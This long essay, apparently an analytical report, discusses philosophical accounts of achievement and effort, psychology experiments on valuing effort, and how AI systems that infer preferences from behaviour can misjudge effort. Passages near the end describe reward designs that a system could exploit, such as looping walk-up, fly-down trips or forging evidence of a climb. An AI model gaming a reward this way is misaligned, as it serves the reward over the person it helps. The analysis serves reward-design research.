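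Counting the years of training doesn't fix Bradford's answer either. Von Kriegstein supposes that a mediocre semi-professional footballer trained as hard as Lionel Messi did, and Messi's play is still the greater achievement. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing Bradford's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, imagines a poet with no training who reads for pleasure and writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, with no effort of will at any stage. It would be strange to say that this poet had achieved nothing.

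Von Kriegstein concludes that "difficult" can mean either that something takes intense effort or that an adult of average abilities would probably fail at it. Carrying furniture down the stairs takes a lot of effort, but nearly everyone succeeds. Hitting two home runs in a softball game may take no more effort than playing the game badly, but most people couldn't do it. Heifetz's performance is difficult only in the sense that most people would fail. Messi's play is difficult in both senses, so von Kriegstein ranks it higher.

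This proposal seems to count a rich teenager's purchase of a sports car as difficult, because most people would fail to acquire one. Von Kriegstein's natural reply is that an average person with the same money would succeed. Yet an average person with Heifetz's talent would succeed at the caprices too, so von Kriegstein must count talent towards an achievement but not wealth. He admits that this distinction still needs work, and Hirji observes that William's masterpieces depended on both his talent and his freedom. An AI assistant is more like money than like talent. On von Kriegstein's account, the test for a result that someone produced with an assistant should therefore be whether an average person with the same assistant would probably have failed.

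Hirji and Dunkle both count a virtuoso's effortless performance as an achievement. For Hirji, the ease of Heifetz's playing shows how far he has perfected a skill. A violinist who trains for months but hurts a wrist before the concert has achieved less than one who goes on to play, so the training cannot be the whole achievement. For Dunkle, the performance is great because other violinists would have to struggle to match it.

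How much people value effort may depend on the setting. Von Kriegstein's *Effort and Achievement* (2016) cites John Nicholls's finding that people value effortless success in competitive settings but are more satisfied with success that required effort in non-competitive ones. If that is right, a system that learned the value of effort from chess tournaments would wrongly predict how people value it in a non-competitive activity such as gardening.

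### Achievements that do harm

Crimes can be achievements too. An art heist may take years of planning, great nerve and exact knowledge of alarm systems. Bradford accepts that such a heist is an achievement, and sees no principled way to exclude worse acts. She is only defining the word here, which leaves open whether such achievements have any value, though on her account the thief has exercised both will and reason.

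She could say that achievements lose their value when their products are bad, but then an elaborate practical joke would have no value as an achievement, a result she finds "schoolmarmish". She could instead weigh the value of the process against the harm and count the thief's vicious aim as a further evil, but a sufficiently brilliant crime might still be good on balance. Her own solution assigns the badness of the vice to the combination of process and product, so each part keeps its own value. Von Kriegstein notes that this still allows an evil achievement to be good overall, the result she had tried to avoid.

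The Simple Product View handles the heist best because it assigns no value to the planning. Dunkle's account concerns what makes the achiever's own life go better, so it might allow that the heist benefits the thief without implying that it was good. A designer can draw on both. Even if effort adds value to a person's life, a system should not let that value offset harm to others or treat a plan's ingenuity as a reason to help with a burglary.

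### Whether people merely make the best of hardship

A sceptic could accept that these accounts describe how people think about achievement, but argue that people think this way because they had no choice. For most of history they had to work hard or go hungry. People who must suffer have a motive to believe that suffering is good for them, and others had a motive to encourage that belief. In his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*, Bertrand Russell traced the "gospel of work" to landowners who wanted to live in comfort on other people's labour. He wrote that the rich preached the dignity of labour to keep the poor contented.

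The philosopher Roger Crisp makes an evolutionary version of the argument. Hunter-gatherers who brought home more food received larger shares and more esteem, so valuing accomplishment benefited them whether or not accomplishment was good in itself. Crisp wonders whether valuing it is "a kind of collective bad faith". According to the University of Oxford's *Responsibility and Effort*, Hannah Maslen similarly thinks it is a mistake to give more praise to athletes who strain than to those who find training easy or take a substance that makes it easy. If the sceptics are right, an AI system that finds people value a result more because it took effort should subtract that extra value, as it would correct for any other known bias.

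Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, replies that Crisp's argument would discredit pleasure as well. Early humans who enjoyed eating and learning would also have done better than those who did not, and Crisp believes that only enjoyment is good for anyone. This answers Crisp effectively, but it gives no positive reason to value effort. A thorough sceptic could decide that evolution has discredited both pleasure and effort.

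People take on difficulties that nobody imposed on them, and this is the best reply to the claim that they praise effort only to make peace with what they can't avoid. If that claim were right, the praise should fade once the effort became optional, as it did for fetching water. But people who could buy better bread still bake their own. Bradford thinks hobbies are especially good evidence, because people choose them for no further reason and many popular ones are difficult.

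A hedonist can answer that hobbyists simply enjoy themselves. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Achievement and the welfare of children* (2009) sets out the hedonist's arguments, concedes that none is decisive, and asks whether anyone would want a life of achievement without enjoyment. Probably few would, but this shows only that achievement is not enough for a good life. Enjoyment alone also would not explain why so many people in the experience-machine studies preferred a real life to an equally happy illusion. The sceptic still has a point about individual cases, since psychologists have found that people sometimes persuade themselves that they like what they have suffered for. A learner should therefore give more weight to the testimony of people who could have had the result without the effort but chose the effort anyway, and very little to that of people who praise effort that somebody else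 has to make.

### What to protect in a student's essay

The accounts give a designer different things to protect, and the example of a student's essay shows how much these differ. Suppose the student must explain the causes of the First World War. With light help, an AI system corrects the spelling and tidies the references. With medium help, it also suggests an argument and an outline, and the student writes the text. With full help, it writes the essay and the student hands it in.

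| Account | What to protect | Light help | Medium help | Full help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Product View | The result | Good if the essay improves | Good if the essay improves | Best, if the essay is all that matters |
| Bradford | Intense effort and competence | Little lost for most students | Some of the achievement lost | No achievement for the student |
| Hirji | The full use of an ability | Nothing lost, perhaps something gained | Less reasoning, perhaps better prose | No ability tested |
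| Von Kriegstein | Effort, and success where most would fail | Little lost | Easier in both senses | Difficult in neither sense |
| Dunkle | Doing what others would find hard | Depends on what others use | Depends on what others use | Depends on what others use |

Dunkle's row follows from his account, though it looks evasive. Suppose only one student has the AI system, and it writes an excellent essay. The rest of the class would need to work very hard to match it, so on his account handing it in would be a great achievement. Dunkle could reply that asking a machine for an essay is a different activity from writing one, and that the student should be compared with other people who ask machines. Handing it in would then be no achievement. Whether it counts as one depends on how activities are classified, a question his paper leaves for later. Without a competence condition, the account has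 no other way to distinguish the student from the machine.

When an AI system does all the work, the achievement might belong to the system. Kieval, in *Artificial achievements*, argues that the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had the essential features of an achievement as Bradford defines them. An AI system that writes a good essay might qualify in the same way. But Bradford defines difficulty in terms of the effort an agent feels, and it is far from obvious that a program feels any. Whether or not the essay counts as the system's achievement, the student achieves nothing by submitting it.

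The row for the Simple Product View depends on what the product is. A teacher who assigns an essay about 1914 wants students to learn to reason about history, and doesn't need the essays themselves. HEPI's *If memory is the residue of thought* observes that a submitted essay used to be fairly good evidence that the student had thought about the subject, but AI now lets students submit essays without doing that thinking. If the product is a student who can reason about history, full help fails even by the standard of results. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that students who had used an AI tool scored 17 per cent lower after it was taken away than students who had never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) likewise found that people did worse when they later worked on their own. These early findings are evidence against unrestricted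 help, but not against every kind of help.

Students also describe a loss unrelated to grades. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a study of introductory programming courses, one student said, "I definitely feel less accomplished after I use AI." Others put the loss at "a tad bit" or "a little bit", so it may be real but small. Across the three studies in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt less connected to creative work they had made with AI and less motivated by it. But they also rated that work as less creative, so some of their disappointment may have been with the result. A follower of Bertrand Russell would also say that anyone raised to believe work is virtuous was bound to feel guilty. A system can learn from such reports what a person cares about, but not whether the person is right.

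Light help, such as correcting spelling, gives the clearest reason to prefer Hirji's account to Bradford's. For most students, correcting spelling is tedious but takes little intense effort, so both accounts agree that a machine may as well do it. For a student with severe dyslexia, it may be the most exhausting part of the work, and Bradford's account then implies that removing it makes the essay a smaller achievement. On Hirji's account, the student can now put that energy into the argument and may write the best essay they can. A designer who follows Hirji would have the system remove difficulties that keep people from using an ability and leave those that require it.

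The system can't tell from the essay which difficulties the writer wants removed, because an obstacle that is a nuisance to one person may be what another values most. Someone practising for a spelling test wants to find the mistakes themselves, and someone like Jones may want above all to prove that they could finish.

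## How to read people's behaviour without treating all effort as a cost

Someone who watches a writer at work learns more than someone who sees only the finished essay, because they can see which passages the writer struggles over and whether the writer accepts help when it is available. But a learning system needs a model of choice to interpret what it observes, and most models of choice subtract the effort a result requires from its value. The easier of two routes to the same result therefore always scores higher, and walking up a mountain instead of taking the cable car counts as a mistake.

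Good evidence supports this assumption. Psychology's law of least work holds that when two options bring similar rewards, people and animals learn to avoid the one that takes more work. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, in their review *The Effort Paradox* (2018), report that rats learn to avoid the more demanding arm of a maze and that people accept smaller rewards to escape mental or physical work. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites an experiment in which people endured physical pain to avoid mental effort. According to Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, influential accounts still assume that mental effort has a cost, though there is no settled explanation of where that cost comes from.

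Inzlicht and colleagues accept all this but argue that effort also adds value. They start from a formula for the expected value of putting in a given amount of effort:

$$EV(\text{effort}) = \sum_i P(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{effort}) \times V(\text{outcome}_i) + V(\text{effort})$$

The sum weights the value of each possible outcome by how likely it is, and the last term is the value of the effort itself. Conventional models make that term negative. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest two ways to model people who want the effort. One is to let effort magnify the value of the outcome, so that V becomes V × (1 + w × effort), where w is how much the person cares about having worked for it. With w at 0.1 and effort at 3, a prize worth 10 becomes worth 13, but a defeat worth −10 becomes worth −13. The other is to define V(effort) as a reward minus a cost, both of which apply whether or not the person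 succeeds.

A helper should distinguish people who value a product more because they worked on it from people who value the work itself. If a shelf fell down, a woodworker who wanted to have made it would be upset, while one who wanted to be sawing and planing might not mind building another. The review finds more evidence for the first attitude than for the second.

### Experiments in which effort added value

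The best-known evidence about products comes from a study of flat-pack furniture, *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012). In it, 52 students received a plain black storage box. Some had to assemble it, while others got it ready-made and could inspect it. Each then named the most they would pay, knowing they would get the box only if their bid matched or beat a price drawn at random. Builders bid $0.78 on average and the others $0.48. Every box was the same, so the builders were not paying for a design that suited them better.

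In a second experiment, with 106 participants, people who had folded a paper frog or crane bid $0.23 for their own work. Other people bid $0.05 for the same objects and $0.27 for origami by experts. The sums and the sample are small, but *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the result and attributes it to a feeling of ownership. Mochon, Norton and Ariely point out that people overvalue their own creations even after researchers allow for enjoyment of the process and other benefits, so a person may pay extra for something they built without having liked building it.

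Many animals will work for food when identical food is available for free, which psychologists call contra-freeloading. Rats, pigeons, starlings and even locusts also seem to value food more after working hard for it. Locusts are unlikely to be justifying their past effort, so Inzlicht and colleagues consider a simpler explanation, that work leaves an animal tired and hungry, which makes food seem better by contrast. That would explain why food is more rewarding after work, but not why an animal would choose to work for it. Contra-freeloading is therefore better evidence of a taste for effort, although a caged animal may just have nothing else to do.

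People can apparently learn to seek effort. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), Clay, Mlynski and colleagues had 121 students spend about 15 minutes on a memory task, spotting letters that matched one shown a few places earlier. One group earned more for harder rounds and for working harder, which the researchers inferred from changes in heart activity. The other group earned random amounts. Everyone then chose how difficult a series of maths problems would be, from 1 to 5, knowing they could earn no more money. The group paid for effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the other group.

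That difference was significant only after the researchers allowed for how good at maths the students thought they were. Clay and colleagues also ran five online experiments, with 1,457 people in total, that paid participants for difficulty alone. The combined difference was 0.22 standard deviations, but only two of the five experiments found a significant difference on their own. The effect is probably real but small, which is about what one would expect from 15 minutes of training.

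Their suggestion about why people usually avoid effort matters more for a learning system. People fail at hard tasks more often than easy ones, and schools and employers mostly reward success, so people may learn to associate effort with failure. If so, a system that observed them only at work could mistake a habit formed by the pay scheme for a basic fact about what they want.

Clay and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a harder problem doesn't show that anyone enjoys it. Their participants might have come to want effort as a cue for reward, without liking it. *The pleasure of effort* describes a follow-up designed to separate wanting from liking by asking about each and recording the facial muscles that people use to smile and frown. The researchers reasoned that signs of pleasure before the task would show anticipation, while signs during or after it would show that people enjoyed the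 effort itself.

Other motives can produce the same choices. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept sorting numbers even when it earned them nothing extra. Some said afterwards that they found the task interesting, wanted to stay in practice or disliked waiting with nothing to do. They may also have wanted to impress the experimenter. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the easier task. Some who chose the harder one seem to have done so because it hardly hurt their performance, so a task that looked effortful to the researchers may not have been very effortful for them.

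How people value effort also depends on who benefits from it. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that people's neural response to a reward was stronger after effort if the reward was for themselves. When the reward was for somebody else, effort reduced the response before, during and after the work. But studies reviewed by Inzlicht and colleagues found that people give more to a cancer charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. The two findings are compatible if people think sacrifice makes giving more worthwhile but don't find it more rewarding. A system that learned from hobbies how much people value effort should not assume that volunteers value their effort in the same way.

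### Liking what one has suffered for

People may value a result more after working for it because they need to believe that the work was worthwhile. Psychologists call this effort justification. In the classic experiment, published in 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills compared how much women liked a discussion group after a severe initiation, a mild one or none at all. Follow-up work has repeatedly found that people who work harder to get into a group like it more, even though the group is the same. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who went through a lot to join a group are uncomfortable finding it dull, and since they can't undo the effort, they think better of the group.

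If the initiation only made the women overrate the group, a helper that removes it harms nobody. The women would have joined the same group with less trouble, liked it a little less, and judged it accurately. But if the effort was part of what made the result worth having, removing it destroys some of that value. Both accounts predict that people will rate the result more highly after making an effort, so high ratings alone cannot show which account is correct.

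In their third experiment, Norton and colleagues gave 118 students small Lego sets to build, to build and then take apart, or to receive already built. The students then bid for their own set and a partner's. Those who had built a set and left it standing bid twice as much for it as for their partner's. Among those who had taken their set apart, the difference was no longer significant, though they had done at least as much work. Enjoyment of building alone doesn't seem to explain this, because both groups had built a set. But the result doesn't prove that builders were justifying their effort, because someone who valued having made a Lego helicopter would also lose something when it was taken apart.

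What people choose next is a better test. Norton and colleagues decided who would build a box, so the builders' higher bids don't show whether they would have chosen to build it. Suppose the builders need a second box and can buy it flat-packed or assembled at the same price. Those who found that building made the first box worth more should want to build again, while those who were only making the best of it should take the assembled one. We could also ask women who had been through the severe initiation whether they would choose it for a friend, who has no past suffering to justify.

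This test is imperfect because people can stay loyal to a mistake, and someone who doesn't want to build a second box may still value having built the first. Timing helps with the first problem. People can't justify effort they haven't yet made, so a preference they express before they begin is less suspect than one they discover afterwards. Outside incentives also help. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people are less likely to inflate the value of hard work when they were rewarded enough for it, presumably because the reward already explains why they did it. If well-paid carpenters value their own tables as highly as unpaid hobbyists do, justification is probably not the main reason.

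### What a 70 per cent preference leaves open

Suppose a person can reach the same result by a hard route or an easy one and takes the hard route 70 per cent of the time. They know both routes well, and nobody is watching. This is strong evidence that they value the process, but a helper can't determine from it alone whether to help.

In the noisy-choice model that Christiano and colleagues fitted to people's comparisons, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference in their worth. Let r be the value of the result, v the process value of the hard route and c the cost of its effort. The easy route is then worth r and the hard route r + v − c. The result cancels out, which leaves

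$$v - c = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The process value therefore exceeds the effort cost by 0.85. But v could be 0.95 and c 0.10, or v could be 3.85 and c 3. As with the weekend hiker, we can't tell which by watching longer.

Now a machine offers to take the effort out of the hard route. Let s be the share of the process value that survives its help. The helped route is worth r + sv, so help changes the person's welfare by

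$$(r + sv) - (r + v - c) = c - (1 - s)v$$

The table shows three people who would each take the hard route 70 per cent of the time. A person gains an amount equal to their full effort cost if all the process value remains, and loses 0.85 if none does, regardless of the effort cost.

| Effort cost | Process value | Effect of help if all process value survives | Effect if none survives | Share that must survive to break even |
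|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.10 | −0.85 | 89% |
| 1.00 | 1.85 | +1.00 | −0.85 | 46% |
| 3.00 | 3.85 | +3.00 | −0.85 | 22% |

The third person might be a keen gardener with a bad back. The digging hurts, but most of the pleasure is in choosing the plants and watching them grow, so a machine that digs would be a great help. The first might be someone who does crosswords over breakfast and hardly minds the effort, so there is almost nothing for a machine to relieve. A model that sets v to zero cannot represent either of them. It could fit the 70 per cent only by giving effort a negative cost, which would wrongly imply that the gardener wants the back pain.

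The designer can get the missing number by offering the person a different choice, between the hard route alone and the hard route with the machine's help. If none of the process value survives the help, the model predicts that the person will accept it 30 per cent of the time. If all of the value survives, the model predicts 73 per cent for an effort cost of 1 and 95 per cent for an effort cost of 3. The designer doesn't need to know v and c separately, because this choice measures the effect of help directly.

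That works only if people choose well, apart from random mistakes. They may turn the machine down because they distrust it for no good reason, or accept it because they are tired at that moment.

### Why more observation does not reveal the mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

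Many explanations fit a climber who always walks up a mountain instead of taking the cable car. The climber may value the walk and be choosing sensibly. The climber might instead want only to be on the summit, and walk because of an irrational suspicion of cable cars. Or the climber may hate mountains and reliably do the opposite of what would be best. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but the first would justify offering a walking companion, the second a cable-car ticket, and the third a day at the beach.

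The third account is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. Reversing both, so that the person wants the opposite and plans to avoid getting it, adds very little to the program. One of the shortest accounts is that the person wants nothing and simply behaves that way. The account that most people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to describe real human biases in detail.

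They distinguish this problem from the milder one of learning from a person who always chooses optimally. An observer could in principle work out what matters about that person's reward function by watching them in enough different environments. Adding a helper to the 70 per cent example creates one such environment. But no number of environments can show that the noisy-choice model describes the person correctly, because a different reward combined with a different bias could also have produced every new choice.

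Normative assumptions can help. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term for premises about a person's wants or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. For example, a designer might assume that a rested person who has tried both routes chooses better than an exhausted one who has tried neither. Armstrong and Mindermann are optimistic that such assumptions exist, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. But effort is a harder case than most, because philosophers who have thought carefully about whether it makes results worth more disagree on the very point a designer would have to assume.

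Learning from behaviour can still be useful despite the theorem. The theorem allows a planner to be anything at all, and even modest assumptions rule out most of the absurd ones. But if a system treats effort as a pure cost, its designers assumed this when they could have assumed something else, and the system did not learn it from people.

### The coffee example

An essay by Meaning Labs objects to inferring rewards from behaviour at all. The writer imagines an assistance-game agent watching them make coffee. It might see the writer smell the beans, pack the pot with care and whistle while adjusting the flame. A human observer could conclude that the writer enjoys the process as well as the coffee, but the essay argues that the agent has no particular tendency to do so, since such behaviour has no special status in its model. Stated goals are even worse, because people who ask a machine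 for something usually leave out what they want it for. For example, the writer wants the companionship that may follow from publishing the essay, and the coffee is a small and perhaps unnecessary step towards it.

A defender of assistance games can answer that whistling is evidence of enjoyment if people are more likely to whistle when they enjoy making coffee than when they don't, so it needs no special status. Suppose people whistle on 30 per cent of mornings if they enjoy making coffee and 10 per cent if they don't. An agent that starts out undecided and hears whistling on four mornings out of ten should put the odds at about 18 to 1 in favour of enjoyment. The reward in an assistance game can also depend on who does what, so it can include a preference for making one's own coffee. When the agent is unsure, it can ask the person and has a reason to do so.

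This is a good answer to the objection that the method cannot represent enjoyment of a process, but the method still has practical limits. The agent can favour only hypotheses that somebody has given it, and it needs a source for figures like the 30 and the 10. The Minecraft assistant's reward ignored who placed each block, so however much a player whistled, the assistant could not have learned that the player liked building. Whistling also doesn't show whether the person would mind if a machine ground the beans. Nothing in the kitchen reveals the companionship either, though a friend would find out about it by asking what the coffee was for.

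### What to ask, and when

Asking people what they want also has problems, because their answers depend on when they are asked. Beforehand, they may underestimate how tired they will get. Halfway through, they may think only about being tired, and afterwards they may justify whatever they did. Each answer is biased in a different way, so a system learns more from comparing them than from picking one. A simple procedure is to ask people beforehand how much of a task they want to do themselves, record whether they accept help at the hardest point, and ask a few days later what they would choose next time.

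| Beforehand | At the hardest point | A few days later | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to do it alone | Refuses help | Would do it alone again | Values the process or having earned the result |
| Wants to do it alone | Accepts help | Wishes they had refused | Gave in to a passing temptation |
| Wants to do it alone | Accepts help | Would accept again | Overestimated how much doing it alone mattered |
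| Wants help | Has no help available | Glad of the effort, but would take help next time | Justified the effort afterwards |
| Wants help | Has no help available | Would now do it alone | Discovered a value in it |
| Wants help | Accepts help | Would accept again | Effort was only a cost |

Satisfaction ratings alone would confuse the fourth and fifth rows, because in both the person says afterwards that they are glad. Only the question about next time separates them. But one answer is weak evidence. A system should give it more weight if the person repeats it after trying both ways, and still more if they act on it when help is easily available.

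A study should also vary who does the work and which part of it they do. If people value a home-cooked dinner less when a machine has cooked it, they might miss the cooking, or they might dislike the machine's food. A researcher can test this by serving the same dish and varying only whether the person, a friend or a machine cooked it. If people value the dinner most when they cooked it themselves, and equally in the other two cases, they value having done the cooking. If they value a friend's dinner nearly as much as their own, the machine's dinner is worth less to them because it lacks human company or care, and a machine that helps the friend may do no harm. Varying which tasks the machine takes over then shows which ones to leave to the person. Many keen cooks, for example, would happily give up peeling potatoes but not seasoning the sauce.

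The system should offer help on randomly chosen occasions. Otherwise people will get help mostly on bad days, and help will seem to make dinner disappointing. Randomising doesn't remove effort justification, which appeared in Norton and colleagues' experiments even though they randomly assigned people to build, so the question about next time is still necessary.

### What people say they want to keep

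Researchers have begun to ask people some of these questions about AI directly. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, from booking travel to coping with distress, and each respondent judged one scenario from each area, giving 2,601 judgments. The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Another was how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do all of the activity.

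People who worried more about fulfilment wanted less automation. After allowing for trust, expected savings, the area of life and several other factors, each extra point of worry on the five-point scale went with 0.077 points less automation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.034 to 0.120). Moving from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" predicts a drop of about 0.3 points on the 0 to 4 automation scale. A second analysis, which treated the answers as ranked categories, found that each point of worry reduced the odds of choosing a higher level of automation by about a fifth. Trust mattered far more, at 0.473 points for each point on its scale.

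Fulfilment may matter more than the estimate suggests. One of the factors that Wheeler and colleagues held constant was how far people wanted AI to take the lead. Somebody who fears losing a fulfilling activity probably wants less AI leadership for that reason, so holding leadership constant may hide part of the effect. The estimate also averages over all the tasks, including some that nobody expects to be fulfilling, such as cancelling a subscription. On the other hand, the respondents were imagining agents they had not used, and most already knew a good deal about AI. The question about worry also leaves unclear what they feared, since a person could find an activity less exciting simply because a machine can do it, even if they never let it.

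Their written answers are more useful for deciding how to help. In 66 per cent of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify, people asked for support or collaboration. In 48 per cent they asked AI to carry out the task or take action, and in 26 per cent they asked for both. Only people who wanted at least some AI involvement saw this question, so the answers don't show what those who refused would have said. But many who did answer evidently thought a task could be divided, as with the cook and the potatoes. Average willingness to automate was highest for travel, at 2.40, and lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51.

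Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked which jobs people find meaningful. They had 202 workers rate 171 tasks that they knew well, on questions such as whether the task required new ideas, made them happy or left them free to decide how to do it. They then had the language model GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks across 512 occupations. They used an index based on patents to estimate which tasks AI was likely to affect. Among computer-based tasks, those likely to be affected scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. Those less likely to be affected depended more on emotional awareness, personal contact and relationships.

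This contradicts the hope that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the enjoyable parts, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. GPT-4o's ratings differed from individual workers' by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale, only slightly more than workers differed from one another. The researchers treated a difference of 0.1 points or more between the two groups of tasks as meaningful, so a slight tendency of the model to rate certain kinds of work as enjoyable could produce one. When they repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, every significant difference except the one in creativity held up, six of seven in all, so the findings on happiness and freedom deserve more confidence than the one on creativity.

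A task's exposure to AI does not show whether workers will lose what they value in it. A designer who enjoys laying out pages may enjoy it just as much when software handles the margins, but may hate correcting layouts that a machine produced. In the terms of the 70 per cent example, the ratings suggest which tasks have a high process value, but not how much of that value remains when workers have help. Ranjit and colleagues propose letting workers mark a stage of a task with a label such as "I want to do this part myself". This would help to measure what remains, because over time the marks would show which stages people keep even when help is available. But a system can act on such a mark only if its reward function distinguishes a page that the designer laid out from an identical page that the machine laid out.

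## How to represent the way a result was reached

A state-based reward depends only on how the world is at a given moment. A climber on a summit looks the same however they got there, so a state-based reward has to be the same for every route. A history-based reward can also depend on how the climber got there.

Suppose a climber values being at the top at 2 points and having climbed there at 8. The effort of climbing subtracts 6 points, and taking a helicopter subtracts 1. Climbing is then worth 2 + 8 − 6 = 4 points and flying is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so climbing is the better choice for the climber.

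Suppose a system with a state-based reward watches this climber, who has only ever gone up on foot. Having climbed is not a feature of any single moment, so the system attributes the 8 points for it to being at the top. It fits 10 for being at the top and −6 for effort, which correctly values a climb at 4. When a helicopter becomes available, the system rates the flight at 10 − 1 = 9 and books it. The flight leaves the climber 3 points worse off than a climb would have, although the system calculates a gain of 5.

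As with the weekend hiker, behaviour alone does not show which account of a person is correct. This system also could not adopt the correct account even if the climber explained it.

### Quick repairs

A designer could get the climber to walk by raising the penalty for flying from 1 to 9, which lowers the flight's score to 1. But the same penalty would apply to a flight home from the summit, which a tired climber might welcome, and the system will still recommend a cable car if nobody has thought to penalize that. Awarding the 8 points for arriving on foot is no better, because the helicopter can land ten metres below the top and the climber can walk the rest.

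Spreading the points over the walk leads to a stranger failure. If the ascent takes six hours, and each hour uphill earns 1.33 points but subtracts 1 for effort, a full ascent gains 2 points before counting the summit. Flying back down subtracts only 1. The best plan is therefore to walk up, fly down and start again for as long as the climber can keep going. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the same problem for a runner who wants to beat yesterday's time but doesn't mind getting slower. The runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and then improving.

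The standard cure comes from a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues. They showed that a bonus for progress is sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if it has a particular form, which without discounting is

$$\text{bonus} = \Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$$

Here Φ is a score for each state, such as altitude. The climber now loses on the way down whatever they gained on the way up, so extra laps earn nothing. But the same change makes the bonuses for a whole trip add up to Φ(summit) − Φ(valley), whether the person walks up or takes a helicopter.

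Suppose for now that the 8 points go only to someone who walks the whole way, and that two people are an hour's walk below the top. One has already walked for five hours, and ends up with 4 points by walking on or 2 − 5 − 1 = −4 by accepting a lift. The other has flown there, and ends up with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 by getting out and walking or 1 by staying aboard. So the first should walk and the second should fly, even though they are in the same place with the same two options. A reward that depends only on where they are and what they do next therefore can't make both choices optimal.

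### Values over whole courses of events

In the 2008 post "High Challenge", Yudkowsky argued that a lasting source of meaning has to be good to pursue as well as good to have. He imagined a computer game that comes with a program to play it for you, and then, as the extreme case, a screen that reads "YOU WIN" forever. If people wanted only the final state of the game, that screen would be ideal. He concluded that values of this kind apply to how the world unfolds over time rather than to its state at one moment. He exempted goals such as curing cancer from this claim.

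One reader objected that the snapshot of the world at the end already contains the history, because memories are physical and the climber remembers the climb. The reader saw no meaningful difference between valuing the climb and valuing an end state that includes the memory of it.

Implanted memories help separate the value of climbing from the value of remembering the climb. Suppose a system can fly the climber up and add a vivid, false memory of the ascent, which subtracts one more point. If the 8 points belong to the memory, this is worth 2 + 8 − 1 − 1 = 8, twice as much as climbing. The climber would come down happy but would have been cheated. Conversely, a climber who walks up, slips on the descent and forgets the day because of a concussion has lost something, but still climbed the mountain.

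A wider snapshot could include worn boots, footprints and other walkers' memories, but in practice no system observes all of this, and one that did could forge it. The climber values these traces as evidence of the climb, so rewarding a system for the traces rewards it for producing evidence. Someone who thinks that only experience matters will accept the implant, but most people in the experience-machine studies gave at least some weight to what really happened.

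### What state-based rewards cannot express

The climber is one example of a wider problem. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning system through a reward that depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, and a ranking of particular courses of events. For each, they proved that no such reward can express some tasks.

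A simple example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A robot that steps left from a given square may have been moving left already or may have just turned. A reward that depends only on the square and the step has to be the same in both cases.

Another of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one of the situations. A domestic version would be a person who wants to share the evening's work with a robot, so that one cooks and the other washes up. Let x be the extra reward when the person cooks instead of the robot, and y the extra reward when the person washes up. The extra reward is 0 if the robot does everything, so x and y must both be positive for both ways of sharing to be better than that. But then x + y is greater than either, so the best plan is for the person to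 do everything. No numbers will work unless the reward for washing up can depend on who cooked.

Abel and colleagues tested how often state-based rewards fail to express a task. They drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial environments, usually with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, state-based rewards failed to express some of the sets, and they failed more often when the acceptable behaviours differed more from one another. The exact fractions mean little here, because random tasks are not human values. But people who accept several quite different ways of dividing a job, as long as they do a fair part of it, have preferences of the kind that these rewards more often failed to express.

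An efficient procedure can either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists, but someone must first specify which behaviours are acceptable, and an environment with only four states and three actions already allows 81 behaviours. Even if a task can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A designer who adds a penalty for using helicopters should therefore not expect that fix to work on a mountain with a cable car.

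Abel and Ho also restate a 2023 theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues that gives the exact conditions under which a state-based reward is enough. The person's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth condition, temporal indifference. Roughly, under temporal indifference, past events can change how much later events matter by a fixed discount, but not which of the later events is better. The preferences of the climber an hour below the top violate this condition, because whether walking the sixth hour is better than flying depends on how the climber spent the first five.

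### Adding a memory

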